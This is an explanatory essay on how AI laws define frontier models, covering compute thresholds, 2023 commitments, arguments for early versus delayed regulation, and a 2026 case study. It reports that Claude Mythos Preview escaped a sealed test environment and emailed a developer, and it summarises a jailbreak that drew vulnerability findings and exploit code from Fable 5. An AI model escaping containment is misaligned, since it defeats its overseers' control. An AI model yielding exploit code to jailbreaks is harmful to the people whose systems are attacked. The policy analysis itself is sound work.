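# Regulating successive generations of AI models: how laws define a class that keeps growing more powerful

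## What it means to regulate a class of models that keeps improving

Most laws on advanced artificial intelligence cover a class of models rather than particular products. Legislators define the class once, but every few months developers release new models that fit the definition and can do things no model could do when it was drafted. Over time, the unchanged definition can come to cover hundreds of models that worry no one, or miss a cheap new model with the abilities the drafters feared.

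The models in question are general-purpose models, meaning that each can do many kinds of task. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), on its page *International AI safety report 2025*, lists writing, coding, translating and generating images as examples. The model behind a chatbot is general-purpose because it can both draft a letter and fix a computer program, while a spam filter is not because it does only one job. American writers often call general-purpose models foundation models.

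A developer trains such a model by running a huge number of calculations over a large amount of data. The total number of calculations is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. People write these totals as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much, or one "order of magnitude" more. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI safety report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*.

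Compute is an input to a model, and more of it tends to produce a more capable one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes a model's performance, a measured score such as its accuracy at predicting the next word, from its capabilities, the kinds of real problems it can solve. A model that gets steadily better at predicting words may at some point become able to solve coding problems. Performance improves smoothly, but capabilities, which are what regulators care about, can appear abruptly and are harder to forecast.

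A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, listed eight examples as of March 2025, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. In May 2026, Sexton listed seven, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The two lists have six companies in common but no models.

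Legal texts use other names for roughly this class, and each draws the boundary in a different place. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, used "dual-use foundation models"; the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk"; and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used "covered models". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, treats these terms as attempts to solve the same problem but warns that they are not synonyms.

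### Trigger and duty

A rule on such models has a trigger, which determines which models it covers, and duties, which the developers of those models must meet. Bommasani and colleagues describe the usual form of trigger, a threshold, as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to anyone above that value. In the United States, for example, a bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as systemically important, and the Federal Reserve watches it more closely.

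The same compute threshold can trigger very different duties. Executive Order 14110 used 10^26 FLOP to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) recounts that the Biden administration reused this threshold in its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 to identify "controlled models", with the aim of helping the United States and its allies keep their lead in AI. Whether 10^26 is too low therefore depends on what a developer who crosses it has to do. A low threshold is a small burden if developers only have to fill in a form, but a large one if they have to obtain a licence.

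Trigger and duty do constrain each other in one respect, timing. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test what a model does only once it exists and count its users only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a duty on handling training data is hard to impose if the developer learns after deployment that it applies.

### A fixed line or a moving one

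The simplest way to specify which models a rule covers is to name one. A rule about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is clear but doesn't cover any later model. People who name a model in a rule therefore usually use it as a reference point and apply the rule to all models more powerful than it.

An absolute threshold is a fixed level of compute or ability, such as 10^25 FLOP, that stays the same whatever other models can do. A relative threshold is set by distance from the most advanced models, so it moves when they do. Kumar and Manning sketch how a regulator could apply a relative threshold. Every three months, the regulator would identify the model trained with the most compute so far. Until the next update, the rule would cover every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute.

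Suppose this year's best model is the first that can guide a novice through a serious cyberattack. An absolute line drawn at that ability covers the model, and so does a relative line. Three years later, when the leading models are far ahead, a small company trains a model with the same ability at a fraction of the cost. The absolute line still covers the small company's model, but the relative line does not, because it has risen with the leading models.

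Pilz and colleagues argue that this is normal. Hardware gets cheaper and training methods improve, so each year the same money buys a better model and the same performance costs less. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Everyone benefits from both effects at once, so the biggest spenders keep finding new capabilities first and everyone else reaches them later. The delay may be short. In its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the research organisation Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

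An absolute threshold therefore suits a regulator who wants to cover every model that poses a particular danger, however old the model is. Regulators may instead choose a relative threshold because they worry about the newest models, whose capabilities nobody has yet had time to learn. For this reason, Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider models beyond the current frontier the most important to include, though they accept that such a high threshold may miss risky models below it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* cites a precedent from chemicals law. The US Environmental Protection Agency lists substances that manufacturers make or have made, and any substance not on the list counts as new and needs a licence. A similar definition of "frontier" would remove a model from the class once regulators understood it well enough.

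Which worry the rule should address depends on whether a model becomes less dangerous as better models appear. Kumar and Manning leave that open, but some of the reasoning in Pilz and colleagues suggests that the answer differs by risk. Defenders with a stronger model could find the flaws in their software before attackers with a weaker model exploit them, which would make a once-alarming hacking ability less dangerous. In biotechnology, attackers may keep the advantage even against defenders with much better models, and an old model that can help design a weapon would then remain just as dangerous. On that reasoning, a moving threshold suits cyber risks better than biological ones, provided that defenders get the better models and use them.

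The choice also affects how many models a regulator has to watch. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning projected these numbers using data from 2017 to 2023. The differences between their median totals imply about 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and about 48 in 2028. The number within one order of magnitude of the largest model stays at 14 to 16 a year. Their intervals are wide (7 to 35 for the second count in 2028) and the projections rest on only a few years of data, so the difference in trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

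A single law can combine a relative threshold with a fixed one. The EU AI Act defines its class as models whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model qualifies above a fixed amount of compute. Heim and Koessler conclude that the European Commission would have to keep adjusting the compute threshold for it to stay consistent with the relative definition.

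### The yardsticks of 2023

Before governments adopted numerical thresholds, people who wanted rules for future models defined those models by comparison with existing ones. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which by the institute's count gained more than 31,000 signatures. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of any system "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

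This is an absolute threshold set by naming a model instead of giving a number. The signatories did not say how to measure "more powerful", and they applied the phrase to training, when nobody can yet test the system. A laboratory that wanted to comply would have had to guess the system's capability from the planned size of the training run.

The pause did not happen, and GPT-4 soon became an outdated benchmark. Kumar and Manning report that by April 2025 developers had released roughly 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, the scale that Heim and Koessler associate with GPT-4. The two obvious readings of "more powerful", greater capability and more training compute, also began to pick out different models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.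 A rule that translated the letter into "ten times the compute of GPT-4" would have missed most of the leading models of that period.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published in October 2023, makes the more cautious proposal that companies renting out computing power check who is buying very large amounts of it. The first threshold could be the compute used for GPT-4 or for Anthropic's Claude 2, so that the scheme would cover those models and anything larger. The Future of Life Institute has since stopped defining its target by reference to a named model. Its Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and the institute's summary of the statement mentions no existing system.

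A second text of 2023, from the White House, also defined its scope by comparison with existing models. On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as listed by Ee and O'Brien in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*) voluntarily promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and publish reports on them. Where a commitment mentions particular models, the scope clause in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits it to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause names GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as that frontier. Those commitments therefore covered no model that had been released when the companies made them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI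 Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), took the clause to mean that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models.

The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the clause sets an absolute threshold, which a great many models have now passed. If it means the frontier on the day of each release, the clause sets a relative threshold, and a strict one, because a company that releases the second-best model in the world has no obligations for that model. The list of names favours the first reading. However, the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, and over an open-ended period the second reading is at least as natural. The document does not provide a measure of overall power or appoint anyone to decide which models are covered.

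The second round of promises that the White House obtained, in September 2023, no longer named particular models. The *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) apply to models more powerful than the most advanced one "produced by the company making the commitment". This avoids arguments about where the industry's frontier lies, but it can treat equally capable models differently. Two companies could release such models in the same week, and one would be committed to testing its model because it was the company's most powerful yet, while the other would not because it had already produced a stronger one.

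The October 2023 executive order used an amount of compute instead of model names. Drafters who still wanted to refer to the ability of existing models added a date. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with enough compute that they could be expected to perform as well as a model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024". Specifying the year removed the ambiguity of "current".

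### Why a generation has no fixed size

A capability generation, as in the law firm's phrase "the next generation", is a set of models clearly more capable than the set before it. It isn't a fixed unit, because there is no agreed measure of how much more capable the new models must be.

For some years, product names roughly tracked training compute. Up to GPT-4, OpenAI used about 100 times more compute to train each whole-number version of GPT than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. But Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor.

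The explanation lies in how developers divide compute between two phases of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge body of data; post-training then shapes it for use. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Then researchers found ways of post-training models to reason through problems step by step, which cut the pre-training needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now takes $20 million and $2 million. Epoch calls the factor a rough estimate from limited data, and its comparison leaves out the experiments that precede the final training run. It also thinks that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at a model to be called GPT-5. If so, OpenAI chose the name after seeing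 the result. A rule that applied to "each new generation" would have covered GPT-5 but not GPT-4.5 if regulators went by the name, and quite possibly the reverse if they went by compute.

Models also change after release. Their developers, or other companies that build on them, can train them further or connect them to tools. Heim and Koessler therefore advise regulators to set compute thresholds by what the finished product can do, and perhaps to leave a roughly tenfold margin for improvements not yet invented. They doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. Epoch estimates that the reasoning methods introduced a few months later improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in compute, which would have used up the whole margin.

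Legislators who count models must also decide when an altered model becomes a new one. Under a second threshold in the final text of SB 1047, a company that trained a covered model further would have created another covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. The $2 million of post-training in Epoch's illustration would have fallen well below the spending minimum.

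## The case for writing rules before the next models exist

Twenty-four researchers from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft made a detailed case in July 2023 for regulating models that did not exist yet. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) accepted that the models then in use did not appear to pose severe risks to public safety, but they worried that later models might. Nobody could reliably predict which model would be the first to help a non-expert make a biological weapon, for example, so they thought it "prudent" for regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could.

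Their definition of a frontier model therefore includes models that could have dangerous capabilities, even if nobody has confirmed that they do. Most of the precautions they propose, such as testing and protection against theft, have to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. To identify such models, they suggest starting with a very high threshold for training compute, perhaps 10^26 FLOP, though they admit that their definition is not precise enough for a law.

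### Three problems with frontier models

Anderljung and colleagues base their case on three problems. One, which they call the unexpected capabilities problem, is that a developer cannot know everything a model can do, because there are too many possible tasks to test. Researchers dispute whether abilities appear as abruptly as they seem to, but users discovered some of them only after release. For example, they found that a model solves problems better when told to reason step by step. A model can therefore pass its tests on release day and become more dangerous later, when someone finds a better way to use it.

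The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing an ability, even one they know about. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get round the refusals. Refusing more requests also blocks good uses, because the same ability often has both good and bad uses and the model cannot detect which one the user intends.

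The third is the proliferation problem, which is that capabilities spread quickly. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a trained one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can make one. Meta gave researchers access to the weights (the trained parameters) of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Rivals can also build their own versions. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it, while an open version of DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 took about two years. Anderljung and colleagues caution that their examples are not necessarily typical.

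The problems are worse in combination. A developer could publish a model without knowing that it has a dangerous ability, which criminals and hostile governments could then use. No regulator can supervise those users, so rules for hospitals or banks that use AI would not help. The paper concludes that regulation has to begin while the developer is still building the model.

They wanted governments to develop safety standards, require developers to disclose what they are building, and enforce compliance, if necessary by licensing the riskiest models. Test results would determine how a developer could release a model. If a model posed severe risks but also had safe uses, the developer might offer it only to customers whose identity it had checked, or only for beneficial purposes. But they also warned that premature rules could become fixed in an outdated form and burden developers for no benefit,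 so they gave priority to work on standards and tests and wanted any requirements updated regularly.

### The dilemma of control

The problem of when to regulate is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his argument that people can still control a technology early on but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that late control is so hard because people and institutions have by then adapted to the technology, and those who benefit from it resist change.

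Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for a related difficulty, that technology changes faster than the law. The legal scholar Gary Marchant, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), writes that this leaves some problems governed by obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight. Passing laws faster would ease the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators would still not know in advance which harms to prevent.

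Collingridge's dilemma is not by itself a reason to act early, since acting early means acting in ignorance. Collingridge advised keeping decisions correctable. Genus and Stirling list several ways to do this, including keeping other options open and choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes. For AI models, that advice would favour offering a model through the developer's own servers, where the developer can withdraw it, over publishing its weights. It would also favour rules that legislators can easily revise, which is close to what Anderljung and colleagues recommend.

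### If-then commitments

Another response to the dilemma is to write a rule now whose main duties begin only when a danger appears. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model can do X, its developer will delay releasing it, or even stop developing it, until safeguard Y is in place. In one of his examples, X is walking a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is ensuring that consumers can't easily get that help from the model.

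Drafters of such a commitment don't have to predict when X will arrive. This makes agreement easier, because someone who thinks X is decades away expects to pay for little more than the tests. But the tests have to detect X reliably. Y may also take time to build. If it takes a year, a developer who starts only when X appears has to hold the model back for a year or break the commitment.

A voluntary commitment also leaves the developer to interpret its own promise. *After Mythos*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites an allegation about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rated the model "high" risk for cyberattacks under its own policy, and critics said it released the model without some of the safeguards they believed the policy required.

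### The argument as premises

Put together, the case for early rules has four premises:

- Making a law takes longer than making a new generation of models.
- Developers may find out about a model's dangerous abilities only after training it, or after releasing it.
- Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.
- Testing bodies and safeguards take time to build.

If all four are true, a government that waits for a dangerous model before it starts work will probably be too late.

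Legislation moves more slowly than AI models do. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it included no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and they took effect in August 2025. The Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. California was faster with SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, which was introduced in January 2025 and took effect a year later. Even that was slow compared with the models, since the lists of leading ones turned over completely between March 2025 and May 2026. Executive orders take only weeks, but the next president can rescind them, as happened to the order of October 2023.

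In some clear cases, people discovered a model's abilities late, though these cases don't show how often a dangerous ability will go unnoticed. How far anyone can foresee the next generation's abilities is disputed. If nobody can predict which will appear, the drafters of an early rule can't list them all, but they can still require developers to look for dangerous abilities, report what they find and repeat the tests after release. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a light reassessment every three months or so.

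Published weights cannot be recalled, but this matters most for open-weight models and for protecting weights against theft. A company that runs a model on its own servers can shut it down within hours. Its control over what the model can do may not last long, because other developers are likely to build models with the same ability, and one of them may publish the weights.

In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former US official said that when government agencies examined earlier models, the companies had to do "a lot of hand holding". The official said the government did not feel ready to test a model alone until 2026. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) ask in *AI Governance by Phone Call* whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could handle the testing load. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance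 Institute, who counted six releases in one recent three-month period.

However, a government could hire testers and fund research on safeguards without imposing any duties on developers. The argument for binding rules therefore also depends on the premise that developers won't take enough care voluntarily. Anderljung and colleagues think self-regulation is unlikely to be enough, partly because companies may not comply with standards that nobody enforces. Events in 2026 gave some evidence on this premise and on the rest of the argument.

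### From Mythos Preview to the June order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the model had found security flaws in every operating system and every browser. When testers asked it to try to escape from a sealed computing environment, it escaped and emailed one of its developers. According to ARI, Anthropic's chief science officer said that these abilities did not come from specialised training in hacking. Hacking was one of many areas in which the model surpassed its predecessors. Anderljung and colleagues had worried about this kind of development in 2023.

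Anthropic kept the model from the general public but, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Forrest says the group began with 20 organisations and later grew to 150. Anderljung and colleagues had proposed a similar approach for models with severe risks and some safe uses, but Anthropic adopted it voluntarily. ARI commends the restraint but argues that little would compel the next developer to do the same. It wants independent experts to check such models before release. Developers would also have to present a "safety case", a structured argument that a model is acceptably safe for a particular use, supported by evidence and stated assumptions. Aviation and energy companies already prepare safety cases.

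The federal government began with voluntary arrangements. NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI* reported that in May, CAISI announced agreements to test new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before public release. The White House also drafted an executive order that would have let developers submit their most advanced models for government testing. Fortune (2026) described a review of up to 90 days before release, but SiliconANGLE (2026) described one of at least 90 days.

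President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump said the order could get in the way of the American lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry concerns that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime in practice. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the opponents and OpenAI among the supporters.

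The dispute fits Collingridge's account, in which established interests resist late control, although this draft would have imposed no obligation on them. In a 26 May article, Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted that killing the order would lead to worse rules later. They argued that if a serious AI cyber threat arrived first, the White House would have to improvise under pressure, and the result would be "indiscriminate and panicked".

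On 2 June Trump signed a reduced version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under its voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The National Security Agency determines which models are covered, using classified tests of cyber ability. The draft's period was longer, at 90 days, but ended at a different point. Because trusted partners get a model before the public does, the government could still have more than 30 days before public release. The signed order, like the leaked draft, states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

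The government signed the order eight weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, which is quick. But the order gave agencies another 60 days, until 1 August, to create the tests and the framework. Anthropic released its next models on 9 June, more than seven weeks before that deadline.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. The general public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work.

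At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. Kahn (2026) reported that night that the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers. Under export-control law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and it switched off both models for everyone.

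In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. The company's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

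If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government did not explain its reasoning in the letter. CAISI tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also rejected harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Public access returned on 1 July, after controls that had lasted 18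 days.

### What the laws in force required

Two laws written with future models in mind were already in effect. California's SB 53 applies to models trained on more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic easily exceeds the revenue figure, and its most powerful models very probably exceed the compute figure. It therefore had to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report with each new model that included a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. The law treats giving outside organisations a model to use as deployment, so the reporting duty would have applied to Mythos Preview as well as to the June models. Anthropic also had to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from its internal use of such models.

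SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. These are mostly events such as actual harm or a model deceiving its developer to escape control. The jailbreak that Amazon found, which caused no reported harm, would not have qualified. The law also does not let California delay a release or withdraw a model. Its main penalty is a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

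The EU's duties go further. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate their models (including by trying to break their safeguards), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties applied to Fable 5 when Anthropic offered it to European customers in June. They applied to Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 only if Anthropic had supplied that model to someone in the EU.

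From 2 August 2026 the Commission could demand information, evaluate a model itself, impose fines and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. In June, seven weeks earlier, it could not yet enforce the duties.

### Whether a standing rule would have done better

Compulsory testing before release would probably not have prevented the suspension. Anthropic says the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible, so someone was likely to find a narrower jailbreak however long the tests lasted.

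A rule could have helped more by settling beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed a suitable test, which counts a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm above what it would be without it. Under that test, officials would have had to compare Fable 5 with models already on the market before acting. After the suspension, Anthropic began to draft a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools. The others are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. ARI's safety case could also have helped settle the question, because a regulator who had already accepted Anthropic's reasoning about narrow jailbreaks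 would have needed new evidence to reject it.

A purpose-built rule could also have offered a milder remedy. Export controls divide users by nationality, which has little to do with whether they attack or defend computer systems. Cyber defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks because of a jailbreak found in Fable 5. If the risk was as small as Anthropic claims, a regulator with power over safeguards could have ordered the company to block the technique and left both models running in the meantime.

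Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts", and that the directive did not meet this standard. But a new statute would not necessarily have stopped officials from using export controls, unless Congress had also limited that power. A careful process can also be too slow. The government acted three days after release. If the jailbreak had exposed the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, waiting for written evidence and a reply from the company could have allowed serious damage. The statute would need an emergency power for such cases, and officials using it would again have to decide before they had all the facts.

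## The case for waiting and regulating uses

Supporters of early rules say governments should prepare safeguards in advance because officials may know too little when they have to act, as those who suspended Fable 5 did. Opponents reply that if nobody knows which dangers are coming, governments will prepare for the wrong ones. These opponents would rather regulate how people use AI and make society better at absorbing harm from any source.

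### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general argument for waiting in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts two strategies for dealing with danger. Under anticipation, a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them. Under resilience, people cope with dangers once they appear and learn from them. Wildavsky accepted anticipation for dangers that experts can predict well. For the rest he preferred resilience, because a society that guards against many imagined dangers has fewer resources left for those that occur, and it learns less by trial and error.

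He also thought safety and danger often come from the same activity. Joggers are more likely to have a heart attack while running, but regular running lowers their risk overall, so a ban on jogging would make them less safe. Hacking ability in an AI model is similar because both attackers and defenders can use it.

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer applied similar reasoning to the internet and later technologies in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should first make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Supporters of this view often cite the success of American computing. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also credits a deregulatory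 approach for America's success with computers, software and the internet, but he doubts the same approach will work for AI.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told lawmakers that his agency won't regulate AI until after problems occur, according to The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

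Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fullest version of this argument as it applies to today's AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI will change society over decades, slowly enough for people and institutions to adapt and stay in control. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

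One argument for waiting is that people adopt AI more slowly than its methods improve. A much better model can appear overnight, but companies still have to build products around it and workers have to change their habits. Electricity barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. A survey, now two years old, found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

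Organisations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis-prediction tool from the company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this and existing regulators, such as the one for medical devices, to keep organisations cautious.

Slow adoption does not restrain criminals, because they can attack a factory without first redesigning it to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, which is known as the offence-defence balance.

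Narayanan and Kapoor argue that harm depends on how and where a model is used. A phishing attack involves gathering personal details, choosing a target and writing a convincing email, and none of these steps is malicious in itself. As Anderljung and colleagues also noted, the model cannot determine which use the user intends. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences placed where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers and staff training. They would also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons. These defences work regardless of which model the attacker used, if any.

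Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent is automated tools for finding software flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. For years such tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders still gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the internet's early years were much rougher. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops and search engines.

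They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models or bans on open-weight ones. Nuclear nonproliferation is partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to models on company servers, and perhaps the publication of research. They add that if such restrictions left only a few models, a flaw in one could affect every product built on it, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.

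Narayanan and Kapoor still support some rules on developers, including transparency requirements, reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers. They regard voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. Their argument does not extend to laws on the present harms of generative AI, such as deepfakes, according to a review in the legal journal Jotwell. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Anderljung and colleagues mainly about licensing and limits on release.

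### The scope of a licensing body

In an essay written in April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Ball objects to the scope of a licensing agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. A drug regulator judges whether a medicine is safe and effective for particular conditions, but a regulator of general-purpose models would have to judge hacking, biology, long-running autonomous systems and whatever came next. Ball struggles to imagine a single body that could do this. He also expects the AI industry and its opponents to put such a body under political pressure.

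A month later, Ball's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026) added a reason to distrust a government gatekeeper on cybersecurity in particular. A software company wants to fix the flaws it learns of in its product, but a government may prefer to keep them secret and use them for spying. If officials alone decided who could use the best flaw-finding models, they would have a motive to withhold the models from the companies that would repair the software.

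The scope objection is strong against an agency that judges every risk, but weaker against a law confined to a few severe dangers, which is roughly what Ball wants. He thinks a laissez-faire approach is "unlikely to work". In his view, markets and lawsuits often fail to reduce improbable catastrophic risks, which is a classic reason for deliberate regulation. His April essay proposes a national transparency standard for the most serious risks, more money for government testing, and private organisations to inspect developers and check their safety claims.

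By May he had gone further and proposed that government agencies set a limit on hacking ability and require developers to delay the public release of any model that exceeded it. The limit would never be lower than the ability of the best open-weight model, so it would rise as those models improved. He doubted that CAISI, with a budget of less than $10 million, could run such a system alone.

The White House had apparently refused Anthropic permission to offer Mythos to more infrastructure companies, although no law gave it that power. Ball also complained about this, calling it "basically a licensing regime" and worse than the Biden administration's approach. His complaint supports part of the case for early rules, because officials restricted the model without a written rule.

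### Early guesses fixed in law

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation tends to create categories and then freeze them. A law might label all of insurance "high-risk", even though reading a scanned form is fairly harmless and deciding a claim can ruin someone. Another law might distinguish only between decisions that are fully automated and those that are not, which would give companies little reason to develop intermediate forms of human oversight. Both examples are rules on uses, so regulating uses instead of models does not avoid the problem.

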